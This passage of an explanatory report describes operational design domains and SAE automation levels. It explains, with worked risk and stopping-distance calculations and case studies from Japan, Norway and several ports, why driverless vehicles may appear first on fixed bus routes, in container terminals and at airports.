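# Operational design domains for autonomous driving: why closed routes such as city buses, ports and airports may come first

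## What is an operational design domain, and what do levels 3 and 4 mean?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A robotaxi company may keep its cars inside one mapped city. A container terminal may run driverless trucks only behind its fence, and a carmaker may let its traffic-jam system steer only on motorways. Many engineers and transport planners expect driverless vehicles to arrive first where this domain is smallest, on city bus lines and in ports and airports, and only later on roads in general.

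Most of the terminology comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014 and last revised in 2021 as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title. Both sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive everywhere).

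### The driving task and the fallback

SAE calls driving itself the dynamic driving task. It covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and using lights and horn. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a bus can perform the whole task while people in a depot write its timetable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides the task by timescale. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, happen in milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or a gap in traffic, happen in seconds.

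Sometimes the system cannot continue driving, for example because a radar fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. The response is called the fallback. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle comes to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system that drives well may still be unable to perform the fallback.

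A vehicle that stops in a live motorway lane has reached a minimal risk condition if it could do no better, even though other drivers may still hit it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of a text for the new UN rules on automated driving, lists possible end states that range from stopping in the lane to stopping on the shoulder or driving to the nearest parking spot. In each case the vehicle is at a full stop with the parking brake on. (UN drafters have begun to write "mitigated risk condition" instead, as in a May 2026 amendment that appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).) The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The two simplest kinds in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Because a vehicle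 may lose some abilities and keep others, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions, so that a damaged vehicle has a next-best option.

### Levels 3 and 4: who must act?

One question separates the two levels that matter here: who must act when the system reaches its limit?

At level 2 and below, a person supervises the whole time. Under the UN text on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, only systems of levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving, because only they can manage every situation reasonably expected within their operational design domain.

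At level 3 the system performs the entire driving task inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over on request. J3016 gives the example of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams and reaches a crash scene it cannot get round. The system issues a request to intervene, and the person takes the wheel and steers past the wreck. A level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after such a request. If the person never responds, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its path. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a last resort.

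At level 4 the system performs the fallback itself. For example, a driverless vehicle that has a failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. No one on board has to be ready to drive, and the vehicle can be empty. Some level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves where there is a free shoulder, but they remain level 3 because a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed.

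Level 3 cars are on sale, but Level 3 appeals less to bus companies and ports. Someone able to drive must still stand by, and that person's wages are much of what the operator hopes to save.

Three properties of the levels cause confusion. First, they describe the roles that the designers intended, so a level 4 bus can still have a safety driver aboard who watches the road and is ready to brake. Second, they don't measure difficulty. A shuttle that crosses a campus at walking pace and a robotaxi that serves a large city can both be level 4, and only the ODD distinguishes them. Third, SAE wrote the levels for "on-road" driving, meaning roads open to the public, including those on private campuses that admit the public. A fenced container yard is outside that scope, so port operators who speak of level 4 are borrowing the term.

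### What an ODD contains

The international standard for writing down an ODD, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023), sorts conditions into three groups.

Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including the type of road, its gradients and curves, lane widths and markings, signs, kerbs, surface and junctions. It includes traffic lights and opening bridges, which change state but stay in place. It also includes zones such as geofenced areas (areas with a digital boundary), school zones, ports and mobile work zones.

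Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and, less obviously, the quality of the data connection.

Dynamic elements are the moving actors: other road users, and the automated vehicle itself.

The standard requires measurable boundaries. If a system can cope only with light rain, the ODD should specify rain under 2.5 mm an hour. Conditions can also depend on one another, so that a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in the rain. They can also include time limits, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. A broad category covers everything under it, so an ODD that includes "rain" without a limit includes a cloudburst, and one that includes a zone includes everything in the zone except what the text expressly leaves out.

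*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything not excluded, from restrictive ones, which include only what is listed. It uses the restrictive kind for a version of ISO 34503 that a computer can read and check. Rules can link attributes, for example by requiring lanes wider than 2.6 metres in any ODD that includes trucks.

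An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, while ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the place where somebody wants to use that system. A council buying a bus service can describe its streets, and a manufacturer can describe what its bus handles, but the two descriptions may not match. ISO 34503 states that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can happen in a real place. Where the place presents conditions outside the ODD, the operator needs some further measure to control the risk.

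Regulators have adopted the concept, and the EU's 2022 rules define the ODD in nearly the same words as J3016. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

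### Leaving the ODD

An ODD protects people only if the vehicle stays within it. According to the 2021 paper on minimal risk conditions, engineers may limit their safety argument to the ODD only if the system has ways of staying inside it.

In ISO 34503, the system estimates the conditions around it as it drives, called the current operational domain, and checks them against the defined ODD. It also has to forecast, because if it notices a boundary only on crossing it, it has no time to respond. When an exit is imminent, the system can ask a person to take over, which suits level 3, begin the manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, or stay inside the ODD by switching to a degraded mode, such as a lower speed in rain. During the fallback, J3016 allows the vehicle to travel outside its ODD for a short time, since the safe place to stop may lie beyond the boundary.

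Some ODD boundaries, such as speed and position, are easy for a vehicle to measure, but road wear is harder to detect. In *Integrating automated vehicles into the transport system*, Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, gives the example of two vehicles on a street with badly faded lane markings. The street is now outside vehicle A's ODD, but vehicle B can continue because it uses different sensors or software. A local authority that does not know this may divert B unnecessarily or let A continue until it reaches its limit and stops in traffic. In trials, a safety driver or dispatcher may share the work of monitoring these boundaries, and the Catapult advises giving such staff plain rules for each section of the route instead of the full technical definition.

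### Three restrictions and three settings

A "restricted" domain can mean one that limits where a vehicle may go, the conditions in which it may run, or who else may be there. These limits vary independently. A baggage tractor at an airport may be confined to a small apron closed to the public, yet have to work at night and in rain. A robotaxi may be allowed to drive throughout a city, among every kind of road user, but have to stop for snow. A bus on an ordinary street follows a fixed route, but anyone can step out in front of it.

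Official categories mostly concern the first limit. The EU rules separate vehicles that operate in a predefined area from "hub-to-hub" vehicles, which follow a predefined route with fixed start and end points. Neither category excludes other traffic. ISO 22737 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2021) covers low-speed level 4 systems on predefined routes. It sets requirements for their ODD and performance, specifies test procedures, and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Low speed is a useful further restriction, but a slow shuttle on a set route can still encounter cyclists.

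The evidence on driverless vehicles therefore falls into three settings:

- A **closed site** is an area or roadway that ordinary traffic cannot enter, such as a container yard, an airport apron or a dedicated busway. It limits place and company together, although staff on foot and vehicles with human drivers may still be present.
- A **fixed route in mixed traffic** is a set line on roads shared with ordinary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Most city bus lines belong here.
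- An **open-area service**, such as a robotaxi, may take any suitable road within a large mapped area.

A bus can fall into either of the first two categories. For safety purposes, driving a bus on a fenced busway is a different task from driving the same model on a high street.

### An invented town bus

The example below is a made-up bus that runs on a fixed route in mixed traffic and is intended for level 4.

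| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One 5 km route on public streets, in both directions, with its stops and junctions | Every other street, including diversions |
| Speed of the bus | Up to 40 km/h | Anything faster |
| Roadworks | None on the route | Any on the route |
| Weather | Dry weather, rain, light snow | Heavy snow |
| Light | Day and night, with street lighting | Street lighting out after dark |
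| Other road users | Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians | No kind excluded |

Each bus covers 100 km a day in twenty runs along the route, or 36,500 km a year if it runs every day. This distance measures how often the bus encounters whatever the route contains, but it is not part of the ODD.

An engineer would need more precise limits than the table gives. "Heavy snow" needs a number, such as snowfall that cuts visibility below 500 metres, and "rain" needs an upper limit, because without one the bus would have to drive in a cloudburst.

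Heavy snow and roadworks can both take a bus outside its ODD, but with different amounts of warning. Snow usually gives warning, so the operator can cancel the service on the forecast. If snow thickens during a run, the bus can slow down, continue to the next stop and wait there with its doors open. The council announces planned roadworks, but a burst water pipe can close a lane without notice. Suppose a repair crew puts out cones, and the bus detects them 80 metres ahead while travelling at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres a second. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, it needs about 41 metres and a little over seven seconds to stop. It stops in its lane before the cones and turns on its hazard lights, and has then reached a minimal risk condition. With a level 3 system, a driver would have taken the wheel and steered round the cones. The level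 4 bus has done all that its level requires, but it blocks the street with its passengers on board until somebody moves the cones or helps it past them.

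## Why is driving without a driver easier on a fixed route or a closed site?

The usual argument for restricted routes is that engineers can identify the situations they need to test. If a bus only drives one road, its engineers can go along it, list the situations that could lead to harm, and design and test a response to each. On roads in general, they could keep adding situations forever, so they would never know when they had tested enough.

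In MLIT's *自動運転車の安全確保に関するガイドライン* (2024), a safety guideline for level 4 vehicles that carry passengers or goods as a service, Japan's transport ministry applied this reasoning to three classes of vehicle:

- **Limited space, fixed route.** Ordinary vehicles cannot enter, or only pedestrians and cyclists share the path. The ministry's examples are dedicated roads, former railway lines and private grounds.
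- **Mixed space, fixed route.** The vehicle shares a set route with other traffic but hardly ever meets any, or infrastructure along the route helps to protect people. One example is a shuttle between a station and a public building, with guardrails along the whole pavement.
- **Mixed space, wide-ranging routes.** The vehicle drives freely on the public roads of an area, as a robotaxi does.

The ministry considered it possible to work out the risk scenarios for a fixed route, and it told applicants to identify all of them. It judged a complete list difficult for vehicles that range widely, and it required applicants in that class to cover the foreseeable scenarios and add an overall safety argument based on international methods.

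MLIT moved a route from the fixed-route class to the wide-ranging class if its layout or traffic could produce more risk scenarios than anyone could realistically list. Under this rule, a bus line on a busy high street belonged in the same class as robotaxis.

Even a quiet route has no finite list of possible events. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of scenarios a vehicle may encounter in its lifetime "virtually infinite", even before counting variations in weather and light. Engineers make the list finite by deciding how rare an event must be before they leave it out. According to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), they can set a threshold frequency per hour of driving, estimate how often each kind of scenario occurs,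 and find the range of speeds, distances and other parameters that covers everything more common than the threshold.

If the invented town bus averages 15 km/h, it drives about 2,400 hours a year. Suppose its engineers leave an event that happens once in 10,000 hours off the list of those they plan for. One bus will meet that event about once in four years, but a fleet of thirty will meet it about every seven weeks. The list may therefore be adequate for a trial but not for a full service.

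MLIT dropped the three classes in the second edition of its guideline, *自動運転車の安全確保に関するガイドライン* (2025), which sorts scenarios instead of routes. Every applicant now considers nominal scenarios (normal traffic in which others obey the law), critical scenarios (a risk of collision) and failure scenarios (such as a broken sensor). An expert panel had recommended this change in MLIT's *自動運転車の安全性能確保策に関する検討会報告書* (2025), so that Japan's method would match the one in UN documents. In slides from June 2025, *自動運転の普及・拡大に関する取組* (2025), MLIT still described two approaches to automation. Commercial vehicles go driverless on limited routes or in limited areas, while private cars can still drive anywhere and move up the automation levels in stages.

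### Risk as a sum over scenarios

A list of scenarios does not show how dangerous a route is. For that, engineers add up the risk from each scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply how often a scenario occurs by the probability that it ends in a crash and by the severity of the consequences, then add the results for all scenarios in the ODD:

Risk = Σ (frequency × probability of failure × harm)

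*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version of this calculation. It was used for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a sudden event, the method multiplies the rate of the scenario by three probabilities: that the system behaves wrongly in it, that this behaviour leads to a collision, and that the collision injures somebody.

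Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the hypothetical bus once in 100 hours. The bus reacts too late in one case out of 10,000, half of the late reactions end in a collision, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. That gives 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.2 serious injuries per hour, or one in 10 million hours. In an example with made-up accident statistics, Werling and colleagues arrive at a human rate of 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours. This single scenario would therefore account for two-thirds of the injuries the bus could cause while being no worse than a human driver.

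Each restriction lowers some of these terms and leaves others alone.

| Restriction | Term it lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (fences, gates, guardrails) | Frequency | Fewer people and vehicles can get in the way |
| Low speed | Failure and harm | The vehicle stops in a shorter distance, and any impact is weaker |
| Detailed map of the route | Failure | The vehicle slows for a blind corner before its sensors reach it |
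| Roadside sensors | Failure | The vehicle learns about a person whom its own sensors cannot see |
| Removal of parked cars | Frequency and failure | Fewer people emerge from between cars, and the vehicle sees them sooner |

Several of these measures change the road instead of the vehicle. MLIT's 2024 guideline suggested removing parked cars, painting warnings on the road and installing roadside sensors to detect intruders. It also let an applicant assume that pedestrians do not climb over guardrails, or that the vehicle does not drive itself during roadworks, if surveys of the actual traffic supported a safe result.

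A fixed route also makes it easier to measure how often each driving scenario occurs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder et al., 2023) estimates these frequencies from data gathered while experienced drivers followed a prescribed route, and uses simulation to estimate how severe and how controllable each scenario is. Such a route is only a sample of where a robotaxi will drive, but it can include every road a bus uses in service.

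Restricting where a vehicle drives helps less with hazards that last. A person stepping into the road is a brief event, but following the vehicle in front may take up most of a trip, and a fault at any moment can cause a crash. Werling and colleagues assess such situations by their share of driving time and the system's failure rate per hour. A route with fewer pedestrians does not shorten the time a bus spends keeping to its lane, so that part of the task becomes safer only if the lane is easier to follow or the system is better.

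Werling and colleagues rate changes to the product definition, which includes the ODD, as usually the most powerful way to reduce risk. Excluding a dangerous scenario requires no new software. But they also point out that a narrower ODD makes the safety standard stricter if the system must cause less harm than human drivers and humans also crash less often inside that ODD. A driverless bus travelling at 20 km/h on a quiet road, for example, would have to cause less harm than human drivers who rarely hurt anyone there.

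### Stopping with passengers on board

Low speed matters more for a bus than for a car because passengers may be standing, so a bus cannot brake as hard. MLIT counts a fall during sharp braking among the accidents that an automated vehicle can cause. In 2024 it told applicants to plan for a deceleration of no more than 0.3 g (about 2.9 metres per second squared) with passengers on board, unless they had fitted safety measures inside the vehicle and confirmed that the measures worked.

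The stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act, plus the distance covered while braking:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, and a car that brakes at 0.8 g for comparison, the formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Bus at 0.3 g | Car at 0.8 g |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 8 m | 5 m |
| 40 km/h | 27 m | 13 m |
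| 60 km/h | 56 m | 26 m |

The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so a bus that goes three times as fast needs seven times the distance.

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a car at 40 km/h can stop with almost two metres to spare. A bus at the same speed that brakes at 0.3 g is still doing about 30 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. To stop within 15 metres, the bus must travel at no more than 29 km/h. If a parked van hides the pavement until the bus is 8 metres away, the limit falls to 20 km/h. If the council clears the van away, the bus has several more metres of view and can travel faster. In both editions of the guideline, MLIT requires vehicles to approach blind corners and junctions without signals slowly enough to avoid a hazard that appears.

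An earlier Japanese guideline took this logic much further. MLIT's *「ラストマイル自動運転車両システム」ガイドライン概要* summarises the design advice for small vehicles that cover the last mile or so between a station or bus stop and home. The vehicles drive at 12 km/h or less in limited spaces such as old railway beds, along a preset path that an induction cable can mark. At 12 km/h and 0.3 g, a vehicle stops in less than 4 metres. That is safe but very slow, and the invented bus would need 25 minutes for its 5 km route, not counting stops.

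The 2025 edition no longer contains the 0.3 g figure. Applicants must now present a driving strategy that prevents injuries inside the vehicle as well as collisions, and the ministry is still working out what to require for standing passengers. The physical limit still applies, regardless of what number replaces 0.3 g.

A driverless vehicle that carries only goods can brake hard without injuring anyone on board. At Oslo Airport, automated snow ploughs with safety drivers braked so sharply after faults that they could injure the drivers, according to *Lessons Learned From Industrial Applications of Automated Trucks* (Log, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2023), and the airport operator, Avinor, made seatbelts compulsory.

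### How far must a bus drive to prove itself?

An operator could skip the sum over scenarios and estimate the injury crash rate from the bus's driving record, but this is slow because injury crashes are rare. Suppose they happen at random at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). If r were as high as 3/n, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n kilometres without an injury crash, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

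To show fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres, the hypothetical bus must therefore cover 3 million kilometres without an injury crash. At 36,500 km a year, this would take one bus 82 years, or thirty buses a little under three years. A single injury crash along the way, even one due to bad luck, would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million kilometres.

The stricter standard for narrow ODDs makes the task even harder. If human drivers on that route have only 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres, it would take 10 million kilometres of driving to show that the buses do better, or nine years for a fleet of thirty.

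The required distance in this calculation doesn't depend on the size of the ODD, so restricting a vehicle to one line doesn't shorten it. Only a few buses fit on a line, so they take longer to cover that distance than a large robotaxi fleet would. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving 200 km a day each would cover 3 million kilometres in 15 days. But every kilometre a bus drives is evidence about the road it will serve, whereas the robotaxis' record is an average over a whole city and may hide a dangerous junction.

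Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by driving alone the "Approval Trap", because it would require a large fleet and many years of testing. They avoid it by examining the parts of the system. In their example, a vehicle has three sensors of different kinds and brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate each sensor's chance of a miss as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vehicle fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the chance of that is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching this figure by testing the whole vehicle would take around 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data.

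The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Thick fog can blind a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) at the same time, which makes the true risk of both failing far higher than the product of their separate risks. A restricted ODD helps because an operator who cancels the service in fog removes one of the conditions in which the sensors fail together.

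### What does a bus learn from repeated laps?

A bus that makes twenty runs a day passes each crossing on its route 7,300 times a year. A robotaxi that drove 100 km a day, spread evenly over a city's 1,000 km of streets, would pass each point once every ten days.

Driving the same route repeatedly improves perception. According to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2022), lidar-based detectors at the time treated every scene as new. Adding unlabelled lidar data from past drives along the same route, which shows the system what the place looks like when empty, improved detection of small, distant objects by more than 300%. In *Unsupervised Adaptation from Repeated Traversals for Autonomous Driving* (2023), researchers used repeated drives to adapt a detector to a new place without any hand-labelled examples. They sorted lidar points by whether they persisted between drives, since a point that is there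 on one drive and missing on the next probably belongs to something that moves.

None of this requires a fixed route, since robotaxis also return to the same streets and can share what they record. A fixed route only makes the repetition easier. What the vehicles learn about a route also goes out of date. At the Brønnøy Kalk limestone mine in Norway, driverless trucks find their position by comparing what their lidars detect with a recording of the route, and Log and colleagues report that staff have to make a new recording whenever the surroundings change much.

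Repeated laps provide much less data on unusual human behaviour, because it is rare on any one lap. Suppose that at one stop a child runs out from behind the shelter once in 100,000 passes. A bus that passes the stop 20 times a day would meet this event about once in 14 years. Thirty such buses would meet it roughly twice a year, perhaps differently each time, while passing the same kerb and shelter 219,000 times. To find out how the bus handles the running child, developers have to stage the event on a test track or simulate it, as robotaxi companies do.

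### Adding difficulty in steps

Some developers start with a small ODD and extend it once the vehicle works there. The French company Navya, which introduced a commercial automated shuttle in 2015, did this partly because it had far less money than the large technology companies. It looked for sites with low speeds and few other road users so that it could sell shuttles early, deal with one risk at a time, and use the income and data to develop the next feature.

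Navya's staff first mapped the route and removed parked vehicles and pedestrians from the map. They then built a "virtual rail" over it, with a speed and driving instructions for each curve, junction and crossing. The shuttle followed this line and stopped if it strayed from it. Early services typically used one or two shuttles on round trips of one or two kilometres, and an operator on board usually dealt with any traffic lights. The shuttles could not drive faster than 25 km/h, so a route with even a short stretch at 50 km/h was unsuitable.

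Navya had to rebuild its shuttles' navigation system, as well as add to the map, to extend their ODD beyond a fixed line. Starting with a fixed line had given the company a working service, but the software could not change the path while a shuttle was running. In a European project that ran from 2018 to 2022, Navya wanted shuttles to pick up passengers on demand, so its engineers made the system assemble routes from pre-mapped pieces. Shuttles could then serve about 73 stops on 9.2 km of roads at Belle-Idée, a hospital estate in Geneva.

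Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, turn the stepwise approach into a test method. They divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs" small enough to test thoroughly, and validate them one at a time. Their example is a locomotive changing tracks in a simulated rail yard in Munich, in clear weather around midday. They split the short trip into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex. For obstacles, they placed plain cubes on the track, with edges from half a metre to three metres, instead of listing every possible object from rabbits to wagons. The system only had to detect that something was there, not identify it.

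A series of 56 simulated runs exposed serious faults. Detection became intermittent when the cubes reached about 2 metres, and the system missed the largest ones. Its map was so coarse on curves that the locomotive sometimes stopped for objects on the neighbouring track. When the track was clear, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. These faults occurred even though a locomotive does not steer and this one had a tiny ODD with perfect weather. The small ODD made the faults quick to find and trace, but did not prevent them. The runs did not cover rain or darkness, which would each need separate tests.

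### Who else is on the route?

The main objection to fixed routes is that they don't make other road users more predictable, even though a bus meets them in fewer places than a robotaxi does. MLIT accepted this point in 2024 when it moved busy fixed routes into the same class as robotaxis, and a bus trial in Gothenburg ended because the city traffic was too complex.

According to *CoSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety system for mixed traffic, violations often arise when several vehicles each make a reasonable decision that clashes with the others. For example, a bus may wait for a gap while a van expects it to go, even though both are being driven sensibly. Engineers cannot remove this kind of conflict by mapping the street more precisely.

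Closed sites keep out most obstacles. In 2022, Log and colleagues interviewed a manager from each of two Norwegian projects. In one of them, at Oslo Airport, six snow ploughs, each 28 metres long, clear the runway in a staggered formation. The ploughs have no sensors for detecting obstacles. The project team considered them unnecessary because staff must already keep the runway free of objects for the aircraft, and air traffic control decides who may enter. Leaving the sensors out even helped, because heavy snowfall would have blinded them when the airport needed the ploughs most. Access control had made obstacles so rare that the airport could accept ploughs that were certain to fail if they met one, with a person in the lead plough as a further safeguard.

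The trucks at the limestone mine detect obstacles, and large stone blocks also keep them on their route. The manager, who worked for the trucks' supplier, Volvo Autonomous Solutions, said of the safety design that "the redundancy here is stone barriers" and that nobody could build such barriers on public roads. Low speed also helped. The trucks drive at no more than 15 km/h where they meet.

On a closed site, stopping after a fault (the "minimal risk condition") also carries little risk. When the trucks at either site lose track of their position or lose their data connection, they stop, and the whole operation can shut down if necessary. Log and colleagues consider this acceptable behind a fence but not on an open road.

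Automated driving is still difficult on a fenced site. Both managers found it hard to protect staff inside the area, who had to refuel trucks or climb out to restart a system. At the mine, dust and ice covered the lidars, and ice pulled down some of the reflector boards that the trucks used to find their position in the tunnels. Both projects took much longer than expected. This evidence comes from only two interviews about young projects, but the managers had good reason to play down these difficulties, which makes their accounts more believable.

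A city can make a fixed bus route more like a closed site by adding a separate lane, guardrails or signals that hold back other traffic. It only has to do this along 5 km, whereas a robotaxi company cannot rebuild a whole city. MLIT's two editions suggest that such measures may become less necessary as the vehicles improve. In 2024 the ministry wrote that a vehicle's own system could ensure safety only in extremely limited circumstances. In 2025 it started from the assumption that the system would ensure safety by itself, and treated road infrastructure as a useful addition.

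Controlling access matters more than having a fixed route. A port can keep the public out of the area where container trucks drive, but a city bus has to pull up to kerbs where people are waiting and pull away while others may still be running to catch it.

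## How do ports and airports run vehicles without drivers?

Driverless vehicles have carried containers in Rotterdam since 1993 and in Hamburg since 2002, long before anyone could ride in a robotaxi. They use very little of what engineers now call automated driving. They follow markers in the ground, a central computer controls when each one moves, and a fence keeps people out. Newer port trucks, and the tractors that pull baggage and cargo at airports, carry cameras and lidar because they share lanes with human drivers. The public still cannot enter these sites, but the newer vehicles depend less on the fence for safety.

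### Guided vehicles in fenced yards

A container terminal moves steel boxes a few hundred metres between the quay, where cranes load and unload ships, and a yard, where other cranes stack them. In Rotterdam and Hamburg, flat vehicles without cabs, called automated guided vehicles (AGVs), make this trip. Builders set markers, typically radio tags or magnets, into the pavement at known positions. Between markers, the vehicle estimates its position from its steering angle and wheel rotation, and it corrects the estimate at each marker. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance driven and the markers are two metres apart, the error stays within about two centimetres.

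This works equally well in rain, in fog and at night, because the vehicle does not have to recognise anything. But an AGV cannot leave the marked area and has only simple ways of noticing a person in its path, so the operator has to keep people away. Owners planning a new terminal can design it around both limits. Shanghai's Yangshan port opened a terminal with guided vehicles in 2017, and Singapore's Tuas port did so in 2022. An older terminal would have to dig up its lanes and move its human drivers elsewhere.

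### From the quay crane to the stack

Suppose a ship brings in a container that a lorry will collect in three days. The terminal operating system, the software that keeps a record of every container, picks a slot in the stack where the container will not end up under others that are staying longer. The fleet software then sends a free vehicle to a lane under the quay crane to pick up the container.

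On the way, the vehicle needs permission to enter each stretch of lane. The traffic controller, which is also software, divides the yard into sections and lets only one vehicle hold a section at a time. Each vehicle requests the sections ahead of it, releases those behind it, and must hold enough road to stop in. At 20 km/h, with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 18 metres to stop. A vehicle 15 metres long therefore reserves at least 33 metres of lane. The controller also has to avoid deadlock, in which two vehicles each wait for a section the other holds.

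A quay crane lowers the container onto a driverless vehicle, which drives to the end of the stack and stops at a transfer point. A stacking crane lifts the container off, and the terminal operating system records its slot in the stack. In a typical layout, a lorry later parks at the opposite end of the stack and the crane delivers the container there. The stack therefore forms part of the barrier that keeps lorry drivers away from the driverless vehicles.

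The traffic controller can prevent collisions between the vehicles it tracks. It doesn't track a mechanic on foot or a lorry that has taken a wrong turn, so its reservations don't protect them. The fence keeps untracked people and vehicles out of the yard. When a mechanic has to reach a broken vehicle, the operator first closes that part of the yard to traffic.

A vehicle that breaks down mainly costs the terminal money. If a quay crane unloads 30 containers an hour and each vehicle needs 12 minutes for a round trip, the crane needs six vehicles. When one breaks down, the crane slows to 25 containers an hour until a spare arrives.

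### Self-driving trucks in shared lanes

At Hong Kong's Terminal 4, the port company HPH Trust has introduced six self-driving trucks that have no cabs and drive in the same traffic as conventional trucks, according to Splash247's *HPH Trust rolls out Hong Kong’s first autonomous terminal truck fleet*. Splash247 describes them as designed to work around the clock in all weather, but a record of stoppages would be needed to show how well they do so.

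Driverless trucks are already common at other Chinese ports. Tianjin opened a terminal in 2021 whose driverless trucks navigate by satellite and on-board sensors instead of markers. The Hutchison group has put self-driving trucks to work alongside human-driven ones at Laem Chabang in Thailand and Felixstowe in England.

Software still picks the container's slot and assigns the truck. But the traffic controller can reserve a stretch of road only if every vehicle obeys it, and a human driver may pull across a reserved lane at any time. Each truck must therefore detect other vehicles, predict where they will go, and brake or steer round them, whereas an AGV relies on the fence and the controller to keep its path clear. The container stacks make this harder because they block satellite signals and hide crossing traffic.

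In return, the operator doesn't have to rebuild the terminal. It can add six driverless trucks to a working terminal, leave the rest of the fleet to human drivers, and buy more if the six do well.

Airports resemble this kind of port more than the fenced kind:

| | Guided vehicles in a port | Self-driving trucks in a port | Tractors and buses at an airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fence excludes the public and nearly all staff | Terminal gate excludes the public | Security fence excludes the public |
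| Human drivers | None | In the same lanes | In the same lanes, with airport driving permits |
| Other hazards | Few | Reversing trucks, staff on foot, blind corners | Staff on foot, moving aircraft, jet blast |
| Weather | Markers work in rain, fog and darkness, but strong wind stops the cranes | Rain, fog and snow can impair cameras and lidar | Rain, puddles and snow can stop the vehicle |
| Permission | Mainly the terminal operator, under workplace safety law | Mainly the terminal operator, under workplace safety law | Airport operator, under the aviation regulator's supervision |

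### What is difficult about an apron?

The airside is the part of an airport behind security control, including the runways, the taxiways and the apron, where aircraft park, load and refuel. Everyone who drives there has a permit and knows the local rules, and speeds are low. Japan's draft rules for level 4 vehicles on the airside, which MLIT presented in March 2024, set a general limit of 30 km/h, reduced to 15 km/h within 30 metres of an aircraft or when towing carts. A vehicle heading towards an aircraft must slow to under 10 km/h within 5 metres of it and be ready to stop at once. At 15 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 0.3 g after half a second's delay stops in about 5 metres.

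In other ways an apron is less orderly than a street. MLIT's test checklist for driverless tractors covers workers who cross the road anywhere, passengers who walk to their aircraft, and vehicles that join from the side at any point. The tractor must recognise a person carrying a large suitcase as a person, and odd-looking airport machinery as vehicles. It must not enter a junction unless there is room for all its carts on the other side. The checklist also covers excessive caution, because a vehicle that gives way to everyone at a busy junction will cause a queue.

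Aircraft have right of way, and MLIT's rules tell drivers to stay at least 100 metres behind a taxiing aircraft because its engine exhaust, called jet blast, can throw equipment about. The rules also forbid driving in front of or behind an aircraft that is starting its engines. Human drivers learn to look for signs that an aircraft is about to move, such as its flashing lights, but lidar detects solid surfaces and not fast-moving air. MLIT's *自動運転L4相当の導入に向けた今後の課題と対応策（運用ルール）* (2024) lists jet blast and poorly visible vehicles among the things that automated vehicles struggle to detect. Its short-term solution is to install cameras and have a person direct the vehicle remotely. A trial of jet-blast detection at Haneda, Tokyo's main domestic airport, still lacked enough data for different times of day and weather in December 2024, according to MLIT's *第19回空港制限区域内における自動走行の実現に向けた検討委員会 議事概要* (2024).

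### Which airports have removed the driver?

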